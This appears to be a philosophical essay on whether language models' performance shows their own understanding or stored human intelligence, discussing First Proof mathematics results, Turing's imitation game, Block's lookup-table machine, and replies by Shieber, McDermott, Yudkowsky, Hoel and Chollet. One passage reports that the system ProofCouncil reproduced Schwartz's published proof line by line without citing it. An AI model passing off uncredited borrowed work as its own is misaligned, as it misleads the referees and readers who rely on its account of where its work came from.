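# Does Behaviour Show Understanding, or Only the Stored Products of Earlier Intelligence?

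## The question and the ideas it depends on

Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether a machine that behaves intelligently is therefore intelligent. Language models raise a version of this question. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. So when a model answers well, the answer may show the model's own intelligence, or that of the people who wrote the text it was trained on. A similar doubt applies to human beings, who owe their abilities to evolution, upbringing and culture.

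### A correct proof and what might explain it

Mathematics is a convenient example because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. In May and June 2026 the First Proof project, a group of mathematicians who test AI systems on research problems, gave four systems ten problems that other mathematicians had solved but whose solutions were not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert referees passed at least one machine-written proof for seven of the ten problems, meaning that the proof needed minor corrections at most.

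A system that produces such a proof might have copied it, put it together from steps mathematicians already knew, or worked it out by applying a method itself.

The First Proof organisers tried to exclude copying. Contributors kept their solutions off the internet, and two candidate problems were dropped after early tests showed that the answer followed quickly from existing papers. Elsewhere copying is harder to exclude. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to one of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. The model may still have found the proof independently, but the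 proof no longer counted as evidence that it hadn't copied. About ten days later the pair had a proof for another of the problems, number 728, and nobody could find a precedent. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that a failed search can't rule one out.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries in a community wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems, with data to the end of June 2026. Roughly 60 entries describe work with no significant human part and no comparable literature identified so far. For about 25 more, comparable literature was found afterwards. So nearly three in ten of the results that looked new when they appeared had something like a precedent.

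Recombination is easiest to see in First Proof's second problem, which came from the geometer Richard Schwartz. He had already published a proof of an analogous result, and all three systems that passed did so by translating that proof into the new setting. One of them, ProofCouncil, followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The referees thought a journal would probably reject a human author for this. But the second half of ProofCouncil's submission contained a construction out of six triangles that surprised them, so the two halves of the proof apparently have different explanations.

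The best candidate for the remaining explanation is ProofCouncil's answer to the fifth problem, about an equation with random noise in it. All three referees called it essentially flawless. It differed from the human solution and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. But its central tool was an existing lemma by the mathematician Khoa Lê, which the system used in a new way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds mathematics benchmarks, points out that a model cannot solve an open problem by memorising the exact result, but that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, which makes it hard to say how novel any one of them is. The difference between recombining known steps and applying a method may be a matter of degree.

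### Turing's replacement for the question

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaces it with a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll would have to settle the question, which Turing thought absurd.

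In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Typing hides looks and voices, so the game tests only intellectual abilities, and the interrogator may ask about anything, including sonnets, sums and chess positions. Turing guessed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

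According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence*, passing Turing's test is enough to qualify a machine as having human-level intelligence, but failing does not rule it out. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be bad at imitating a person, just as a person would be bad at imitating a fast calculator.

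He also had the worry about copying in view. Examiners, he pointed out, already use a version of the game, the oral examination, to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his specimen a machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. Would "a spring day" do as well? It wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants that comparison. Questions like these go where a memorised answer is unlikely to reach, and Turing contrasted a machine that could keep this up with a mere recording of somebody reading a sonnet. (The philosopher Ned Block later imagined a machine that could keep it up by looking every reply up in a prepared list.)

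Turing rejected as plainly false the common assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. If the assumption were true, there would be no merit in working those consequences out. Anyone who dismisses a proof as recombination because all its ingredients were already in print needs to answer this argument.

People disagree about whether current models pass, partly because there is no single agreed test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes a friendly conversation with an ordinary user, which models now pass daily, from aggressive probing by an expert who knows how to expose weaknesses. Like Turing, he thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. That may be right for many social questions, but it doesn't help with the proof, since referees could take a system to understand geometry when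 it had only transcribed Schwartz.

### Performance, disposition and competence

Behavioural performance is what a system does in response to what it is given, whatever goes on inside. A disposition covers what the system would do, including in circumstances that never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Competence is the underlying ability, which may show well or badly on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the contrast between competence and performance familiar in the 1960s, when he separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from slips of the tongue and lapses of memory. Competence can also differ where dispositions are the same. A child who can multiply and a child with a very long multiplication table may be disposed to give the same answers to every problem in the table.

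The First Proof results show that performance tracks competence only loosely. ProofCouncil is a harness, a program that calls a language model many times and manages its work. It mainly calls OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. On the fifth problem, ProofCouncil produced the flawless proof at a cost of $313. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which is much the same model working on its own, cost $11 and misstated a published result at the decisive step, and all three referees rejected its attempt. The wording of a request can matter as much as the money spent. Barreto and Price found that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, made little headway on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was.

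A failure is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. A success can wrongly suggest an ability if the answers were in the training text. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this data contamination and note that outsiders have trouble checking for it because commercial developers often don't disclose their training data.

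### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

Intelligence is a general capacity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the capacity to think extensively and well. Understanding always has a particular object, such as Möbius bands, French, or why the bridge fell down. A slow person may understand topology thoroughly while a quick and able one understands none of it. In this report, understanding means the ability to grasp how things in a subject are connected, which a person shows by explaining, applying and extending what they grasp.

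Whether the system is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, is a separate question. Some philosophers hold that nothing can have thoughts about the world unless it also has feelings, and others disagree. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks. He accepted that there are real mysteries about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve them before asking how well a machine can play the imitation game. The question about the proof can also be asked without solving them.

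Philosophers disagree about what else understanding involves. On one account, which owes a good deal to Gilbert Ryle's work in the 1940s, understanding is an ability and nothing more. Someone who can prove a theorem, adapt it to a new case, spot the error in a false version and answer questions about each step understands it. If that is right, enough behaviour under enough different conditions comes close to settling whether understanding is present.

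Another account ties understanding to explanation. A student may check every line of a proof, know that the theorem is true and still not see why, because the student doesn't grasp which steps matter most or how they depend on one another. Some of the referees' complaints fit this description rather well. For the sixth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a complete and correct proof that followed the general strategy of the human one, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", as one referee put it. Across the whole batch, the machine-written proofs tended to cover routine steps in great detail and hard ones only briefly. This suggests a lack of understanding, but only up to a point, since many human mathematicians write badly about things they understand. There was also an exception on the seventh problem, where one referee found ProofCouncil's proof the closest to what "an actual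 mathematician" might write.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that a mind carries a small-scale model of reality, which it can run to predict what would happen. On this third account, understanding a subject means having such a model and using it to produce answers. Behaviour can then support a claim of understanding but can't fully establish it, because the claim is about the model inside the system. People who read the same transcript and disagree about whether a system understands sometimes disagree only about which of these accounts to use.

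### How developers make a language model

Turing doubted that anyone would program a player of the imitation game by hand. He estimated that the job would take sixty workers fifty years, if none of their work was thrown away. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it. The way AI systems are built today is closer to this than to ordinary programming.

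Developers begin by collecting text such as web pages, books, encyclopaedias and computer code. They filter out junk and duplicates, partly so that the model won't memorise passages that recur. Van Duijn and colleagues report that SmolLM3, a small model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) shows a common method that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".

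Then comes pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this with the token that really does come next and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to make that token a little more probable. Over the whole body of text it tries to make this sum as large as possible:

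$$L=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of preceding tokens the model can see, and $\Theta$ is the model's weights. The formula has no term for truth, proof or meaning. A large amount of human work enters at this stage, as the text the model learns to predict.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not much good at answering requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, some written by people and others generated by larger models. Developers commonly then tune the model to preferences, training it towards the kind of output that human raters prefer. Sometimes another model does the rating, guided by principles that people wrote.

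In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model tries a problem many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. People supply the problems and the checker but needn't supply the solutions, so a model can arrive at a line of reasoning that no person wrote out for it. However, the model starts from what it learned in pretraining, and its developer may already have trained it on worked solutions. It is hard to determine how much of the resulting skill to credit to the earlier human text.

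After training, the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can still pick up a pattern from examples in the request without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A system may also fetch material while it works. First Proof's set-up allowed some downloading of papers, so Schwartz's argument could have reached a system through its training or during the test.

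### The main answers

The stored-intelligence view, which is based on this human input, is that a model's good performance displays the intelligence of the people whose work the model preserves. On this view, a correct proof from a model is like a correct proof in a library book, which is evidence that somebody understood the theorem but not that the book does.

Others think performance is good evidence of the system's own understanding, at least when it extends to new cases and stands up to questioning. Unlike such a system, a library book can't answer a follow-up question or adapt its proof when somebody changes the theorem. On this view, whether a system has an ability is a separate question from where the ability came from.

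Another answer applies the argument from origins to people. Turing wondered who could be certain that his own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has made a parallel argument from evolution. On this view, human abilities are inherited too. If inherited ability doesn't count as one's own, then people don't understand anything either. If it does count, then the fact that a model got its abilities from human authors isn't enough to show that it lacks understanding.

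## A machine that answers from a prepared list

Ada Lovelace held something like the stored-intelligence view a century before electronic computers. In 1843 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought this a fair account of the evidence she had, but he didn't think it showed that no machine could ever think for itself. He added that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he was careless in working out what they would do. A critic might credit the surprise to Turing's own mind rather than to the machine. Turing replied that the same is true of a surprise from a person or a book.

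Lovelace's remark applies to almost any machine that follows instructions, so it doesn't distinguish intelligent machines from unintelligent ones. Ned Block described a much clearer case, a machine whose makers have written down every answer in advance. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) rejects Block's conclusion but calls Block's argument the strongest to date against treating Turing's test as proof of intelligence.

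### Block's argument

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than someone else. He makes the definition as strong as he can before attacking it.

Passing Turing's test is an inadequate definition of intelligence because human judges are unreliable. They might mark an intelligent machine down for sounding like a machine, and simple tricks can fool them. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and turning them into questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge from the definition and grants that somebody can say what makes a reply sensible. He defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to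 any sequence of remarks. He specifies a capacity because a paralysed person, or an intelligent person pretending to be stupid, has it without showing it.

The usual objections to behaviourism don't work against the claim that intelligent behaviour shows intelligence. People can pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour doesn't prove pain, but faking intelligence perfectly on every topic seems to require intelligence. Block's machine is a counterexample, because it does this without being intelligent.

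English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which the party who types every second sentence always says something sensible. Block calls these sensible strings. Even nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the conversation opens with "Let's see you talk nonsense". A very large, clever and well-funded team could in principle list all the sensible strings. Block suggests that they keep the replies in character by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say.

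The team records the list on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up and does nothing else.

The team could also arrange the material as a branching tree, with one reply to each possible opening, one reply to each possible answer to that reply, and so on. This would save much tape without making the machine any cleverer. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out that the list must also include timings. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that took the same time over both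 would be recognisable as a machine.

If the team has done its work correctly, the machine has a sensible reply to anything anyone could type in that hour, so it meets the definition. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits "is that of its programmers". He concludes that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that how the system produces the behaviour also matters. He calls this view psychologism. Shieber notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already made the basic point in 1956, when they remarked that a machine with a suitable dictionary of stored responses would satisfy Turing's definition without doing what people ordinarily mean by thinking.

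Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily" as he says, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, and any of the $10^{15}$ might come at each place, so the number of strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}.$$

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim, whether or not anyone could build the machine.

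### Whose intelligence the replies show

Block compares his machine to a two-way radio. If an intelligent person is at the other end, sensible replies will come out of the radio, but nobody gives the radio credit for them. That person has to hear each question, however, while the machine's programmers never hear any and may all be dead by the time the conversation starts. So the string-searching machine itself has a capacity for sensible replies, which the radio lacks, and that is why it is a problem for the definition.

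Block's other comparison is a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who finds this out stops treating the games as evidence of his intelligence. To the extent that a performance merely echoes someone else's intelligence, it is misleading evidence about the performer, and Block thinks this is part of the ordinary concept of intelligence.

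Block says in a footnote that the machine's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on where its answers came from, though the radio and chess player examples suggest that it does. The programmers explain why the machine seems intelligent, but it would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence through a cosmic accident, because all it does is match strings.

A machine can be intelligent even if its intelligence has a human source. Block makes this point in answering the objection that, on his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replies that if people ever make an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its intelligence will then be its own, just as a person's is, even if the parents needed enormous skill to produce it. The string-searcher is different because identifiable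 people wrote its replies. If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that particular conversation and deserves the credit for it.

The argument shows only that one kind of processing isn't intelligent, however good its results, so it establishes little about machines that aren't lookup tables. It doesn't show that being built by people, or being full of their words, makes a machine unintelligent. Block also doesn't think a machine has to work the way people do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are quite different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that. In his view, the string-searcher lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.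 Block wished he could say more about this richness, but he didn't think his argument needed a fuller account. People could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if they had no better definition.

A language model's weights are far too small to hold a complete table of conversations, but that doesn't show that its processing is rich. Block also describes a hybrid, a machine with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a set of tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. A model could resemble the hybrid on some questions and a genuine problem-solver on others, and the two halves of ProofCouncil's proof for Schwartz's problem may differ in this way. Only tests can establish how often models do each.

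It is also unclear whether Block's phrase about mechanisms for learning covers training, which is a learning procedure but normally ends before anyone uses the model. One could say that the model has learned, or that it contains the results of learning, and Block's example doesn't settle which description to use.

A critic might ask Block what he would say if he turned out to be a string-searcher. He compares this to asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. The atheist can admit that God would then exist and still remain an atheist. Block isn't sure what he would say about human intelligence. Perhaps the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, in which case his machine would count as intelligent. In another footnote he leans the other way and says that string-searchers fail a minimum requirement for intelligence, whoever they are. But he sees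 no serious chance that people are like this. If they were, somebody would have had to record both his paper and the reader's reactions to it long ago and put them into the reader's brain. Experiments in cognitive psychology, though crude, also count overwhelmingly against the idea. His position therefore depends partly on the factual claim that people do something richer than looking things up.

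### Whether the behaviour has a flaw after all

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but disagrees about why. He thinks the fault is in its linguistic behaviour. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism, and what goes on inside a speaker doesn't matter to psychology. He cites Wittgenstein's idea that there might be chaos inside the speaker.

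This reply requires a flaw in the behaviour that a longer or better list couldn't repair, and such a flaw is hard to find. Block considers some candidates. One is that a tape recorded last year can't supply sensible answers about this week's news. But a person can also be ignorant of the news, and the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard none for twenty-five years. Another is that a tape made for an hour's conversation runs out after an hour. But no human being could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, either.

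The critic can insist that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, while the machine couldn't. Block agrees, but points out that the critic is now talking about memory, motivation and the mechanisms that process language, and so has given up on defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

McDermott mentions a more practical weakness, which is that judges could expose the machine by comparing notes. If two of them make the same remarks to the tree version, they will get identical replies, down to the pauses, which wouldn't happen with a person. But a team that can write one such tree can presumably write a different one for each judge, so this flaw doesn't seem serious enough to save behaviourism.

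### Shieber's limit on what a memory could hold

Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible. He asks what passing the test would be evidence for, given that the machine being tested has to fit inside the universe.

He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose somebody claims to know that two enormous networks of dots and lines have different structures, but checking the claim directly would take far too long. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles it and asks which one it was. An expert can tell if the structures really are different, but if they are the same, anyone can only guess, and the chance of guessing right $k$ times in a row is 1 in $2^k$. A run of correct answers therefore soon leaves the checker with negligible doubt, although it isn't a proof in the ordinary sense.

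Shieber treats a conversation as a challenge of this kind. Say that a system lacks a general capacity for conversation if it can reply sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning. The chance that it nevertheless does well on more than three quarters of $k$ lines chosen at random is less than

$$e^{-k/16}.$$

This probability is about 1 in 500 with 100 trials and about 1 in $10^{27}$ with 1,000. A good record on a random sample is therefore strong evidence about how the machine would answer the questions nobody asked. A machine that relies on memory must have stored answers to those questions too. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so the list must as well.

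How long must the conversation be before no list could cope? Shieber deliberately overestimates the memory available. He supposes that one bit fits into every cube with sides of $10^{-35}$ metres, the scale below which physicists don't expect anything to store information. He takes the volume of the accessible universe to be at most $10^{79}$ cubic metres. This gives about $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so every further character doubles the number of conversations that might have occurred. The number reaches $10^{200}$ after

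$$\log_2 10^{200}\approx 670$$

characters, or about 140 words. People speak at around 200 words a minute, so less than a minute of unrestricted conversation is enough to expose a memorised table. If the estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, the test would still take only about 800 words.

Block had already answered an early form of this argument. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to him that the definition should require a system to reply sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search. Block said this gave him what he wanted, because the definition now included a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the whole tape could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that, under current physics, any region can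 hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides. He grants that the extra condition concerns the inside of the machine, but claims that an outside test can check it if the tester accepts a very weak assumption about physics.

Block seems to be right about the concept and Shieber about the evidence. Shieber's result is more useful to people looking at a transcript and wondering what produced it, though it is narrow. It rules out a complete list but not a system that stores a great deal of text and adapts it well, and Shieber doesn't claim to have shown that everything that passes is intelligent.

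It also depends on the questioner choosing the questions freely. A published transcript proves little to anyone else, because the questioner may have stuck to subjects that the system was known to handle well. It also doesn't protect against relays. Jones can convince each grandmaster because his moves come from a real expert on the other board. Impostors have used the same trick on computer systems that check identity, passing each challenge to the genuine owner and sending back the reply.

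### McDermott's optimised mind

Block also described machines that don't need an enormous list. One is a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of a particular person's psychology. The robot uses the theory to work out what that person would say, and says it. Block thought it far from obvious that calculating somebody's thoughts amounts to thinking them. But the robot's processing is rich, so it is hard to fault on the grounds he used against the string-searcher. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this part of the paper went too far, even if its hedges kept it literally true.

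McDermott starts from a program of roughly this sort. He asks readers to accept that cognitive science might one day produce a computational model of the human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its results beforehand and storing them. If an automatic process did this thoroughly enough to the model of a mind, with a limit of one hour, it would produce Block's table. Anyone who credits the original program with mental states should then credit the optimised version with them too, since it would be just as intelligent and only have a shorter lifespan. According to McDermott, people think otherwise because they look at the small search program, which is certainly stupid, when they should consider the table as a whole.

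This does weaken one of Block's points. If an automatic process made the table, no programmer thought of the pun, and the intelligence doesn't straightforwardly belong to anyone else. However, Block had said that the machine would be equally stupid if nobody had made it. His complaint was about the processing, and storing the results in advance avoids the processing later. McDermott concludes only that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. That may be true, but Block's verdict still seems more natural.

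### Yudkowsky's question about where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks a question that philosophers' thought experiments usually skip. "GLUT" stands for Giant Lookup Table and "GAZP" for Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle. Zombies, in philosophy, are beings that behave like people but aren't conscious. The essay is about consciousness, but most of its reasoning also applies to intelligence.

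A table that can hold up its end of any conversation is extremely improbable. Yudkowsky calculates that even for twenty remarks of ten words each, in a simplified English of 850 words, it would need $7.6\times10^{585}$ entries. Almost every way of filling them in produces gibberish, so something must explain why this table makes sense. The obvious explanation is that somebody took a full description of a human brain and computed its response to every possible input. In that case, the table is like a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness because there is a person on the other end of the line.

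Suppose instead that a random process produced a vast bin of tables and somebody pulled out one that talks like a person. Then whatever picked that table needs explaining, and it probably involved a mind. If a philosopher stipulates that the pick was pure luck, Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher's own mind is choosing the table by specifying which one to imagine. He thinks a table really drawn by pure chance wouldn't be conscious.

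The essay even anticipates something like a language model. Yudkowsky says that if a chatbot remixes what people have written about consciousness, then at least the people who wrote the original text were conscious. By the same reasoning, sustained sensible behaviour is good evidence of intelligence somewhere in the history that led to it. This is a concession to people who trust behaviour, and it holds even for Block's machine. But it doesn't establish where in that history the intelligence is, or whether it is in only one place. A pupil's essay, for example, depends partly on the teacher's intelligence and may also depend on the pupil's.

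Yudkowsky's account also raises a problem for McDermott, who stipulates that no sentient beings may act out all the replies while the table is being built. Yudkowsky holds that computing a brain's response to every possible input would create an unimaginable number of people, most of them insane. If he is right, it is doubtful that anyone could turn a model of a mind into a table without breaking McDermott's rule.

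### Hoel's argument from fixed weights

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) uses the lookup table in a new way in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. His conclusion concerns only consciousness, and he refers to the models' intelligence without irony, but someone could try the same reasoning on intelligence.

A theory of consciousness predicts what a system experiences from how the system works inside. Experimenters compare this prediction with what they infer from the system's behaviour, including its reports. Another system could give the same outputs for the same inputs by different means, and experimenters would infer the same experience from its behaviour. If the theory's prediction changes with such a replacement, it conflicts with the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified when such conflicts are systematic. If the prediction never changes, the theory must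 depend only on inputs and outputs. Hoel calls such a theory trivial because no experiment could contradict it.

A lookup table has no inner activity for a theory to appeal to, so only a trivial theory could call it conscious. Hoel then links the table to a language model. As long as the weights stay fixed, the model computes a fixed function of the text it receives. A simple neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate that function as closely as anyone likes, and a table can list it. He writes the chain as

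$$L \leftrightarrow N \leftrightarrow M,$$

where $L$ is the table, $N$ the simple network and $M$ the language model. Any property that the model has and the table lacks changes somewhere along this chain, while the behaviour doesn't. A theory that calls the model conscious because of such a property is therefore falsified, and a theory that ignores all such properties is trivial. If some testable and non-trivial theory of consciousness is true, as Hoel assumes, then the model isn't conscious.

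Hoel thinks his argument doesn't apply to people, because they never stop learning. A fixed table gives the same answer to the same question every time, so it can't replace something that changes with each experience. He doesn't count in-context learning, because the system feeds the whole conversation back into the model at every turn. He limits his result to plain models in use and leaves open what might be true of them during training.

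A table could imitate a learner if it looked up the entire history along with the latest remark. Hoel doesn't count such a table as a fair replacement, because it takes in a different kind of input from the learner. But Block's machine also looks up the whole conversation so far. Hoel therefore has to say that it isn't a fair replacement for Aunt Bertha, although a similar table is a fair replacement for a language model.

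The blogger julianrdcosta raises an objection like Shieber's in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*. The small language model Pythia-12B takes up about 40 gigabytes, but a table of its output for every possible input would take up $1.8\times10^{9641}$ bytes. Nobody could build that table or watch it answer a question, so there is no behaviour from which to infer anything, and the comparison Hoel needs never takes place. A commenter under the essay, evidently Hoel, replies much as Block did. If a machine that could be defined mathematically would refute general relativity, physicists couldn't ignore it just because it was too big to build. He adds that the table is only the extreme end of the chain, and that the simple network would serve instead.

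That answer is fair as far as it goes, but it weakens one of Hoel's reasons for treating people differently, which is that known methods could construct the substitutes for a language model, while it is less clear that anyone could even define a substitute for a brain. If practical limits don't matter, it is irrelevant whether anyone could build the substitutes, and the only question left is whether a substitute for a brain can be defined.

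In *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, another blogger, jackmastermind, objects to the assumptions. Medieval scientists might agree to count anything that looks like water as water, then discover that ethanol looks the same and announce that they have refuted the theory that water is H₂O. They would do better to reconsider how they identify water. Similarly, someone who discovers that a lookup table is producing the replies can withdraw the inference from behaviour and keep the theory about what goes on inside. People do this with Jones when they find out about the second chessboard.

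This seems the right response for intelligence, and it means that a model's equivalence to a table can't show that the model lacks intelligence. The essay by julianrdcosta compares two chips that multiply single digits. One is a memory of about 3,000 transistors that stores the hundred products. The other is a circuit of about 1,500 transistors that calculates each product by shifting and adding. Both give 56 for seven times eight, and nobody would take the memory chip as proof that the adding circuit doesn't multiply.

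## The view that trained models reproduce the products of human thought

A language model isn't a lookup table, so anyone who holds the stored-intelligence view needs a reason that also applies to machines that learn. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He holds that intelligence is what a person or machine uses to acquire a skill, and that the skill is a product, which can exist in a machine with none of the intelligence that went into making it.

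### How to buy a skill

Suppose an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test, works out how to solve puzzles of that type, and writes a program that solves them. Chollet says the only intelligence at work is the engineer's, and he compares the program to the ink and paper that hold a proof. The engineer could start on a completely different problem, but the program couldn't. Block said something similar about the programmers of his string-searcher, but Chollet's program calculates its answers instead of looking them up, and it may solve puzzles of that type that the engineer never saw.

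Besides building in knowledge, developers can add training data to give a program skill without intelligence. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, with a good move for each. When it meets a new situation, it plays the move stored for the most similar one. It can generalise a little, but more data never makes it better at generalising. With enough data, it can still master any game that can supply unlimited examples.

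His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a machine did something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet answers that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using an ability they could have applied to many other things. A chess program may have got its skill in a way that would be useless for anything else. On this argument, how a skill was acquired affects what it is evidence of.

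### Measuring the learner

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives later that is new to it. Generalisation difficulty is how much the later cases require beyond the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training.

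He makes these exact by measuring information as the length of a computer program. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s\mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it gets $t$ for free. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does a task well enough, $M_0$ the system before training and $T$ the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. Then priors $P$ and generalisation difficulty $G$ are

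$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid M_0)}{H(S)},\qquad G=\frac{H(S\mid T,M_0)}{H(S)}.$$

Experience $E$ is a sum over the steps of training, where $M_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives there:

$$E=\frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t\big[H(S\mid M_t)-H(S\mid M_t,d_t)\big].$$

Chollet also weights tasks by their value and averages over the different ways training might go. Leaving that aside, each task contributes

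$$\text{skill}\times\frac{G}{P+E}.$$

He describes two learners who take the same hundred lessons. One has learned enough after ten, and the other needs all hundred. To put invented numbers on this, suppose $S$ is 1,000 bits long and both learners start with 200 of those bits, so $P=0.2$. Let $G$ be 0.5 and let both reach a skill of 1. The fast learner gets the other 800 bits from its first ten lessons, so $E=0.8$. The remaining ninety lessons add nothing, because they contain nothing new to it. The slow learner keeps missing things, so the same material is still new when it comes round again. If each lesson offers it 48 bits on average, $E=4.8$. The scores are

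$$\frac{0.5}{0.2+0.8}=0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5}{0.2+4.8}=0.1.$$

The two finish with the same skill, but the fast learner counts as five times as intelligent on this task. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would have $G=0$ and score zero, however well it performed.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems with similar starting knowledge on tasks that are new to both the systems and their developers. He designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose.

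A language model is hard to place in this scheme. For a network that learns one game, Chollet treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as its product. By the same reasoning, a finished language model would be a product too, but it is arguably also a learner because it can learn in context. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent. He thought the neural networks of 2019 could handle only cases close to their training data, but that was a judgement about those networks and doesn't follow from his definition.

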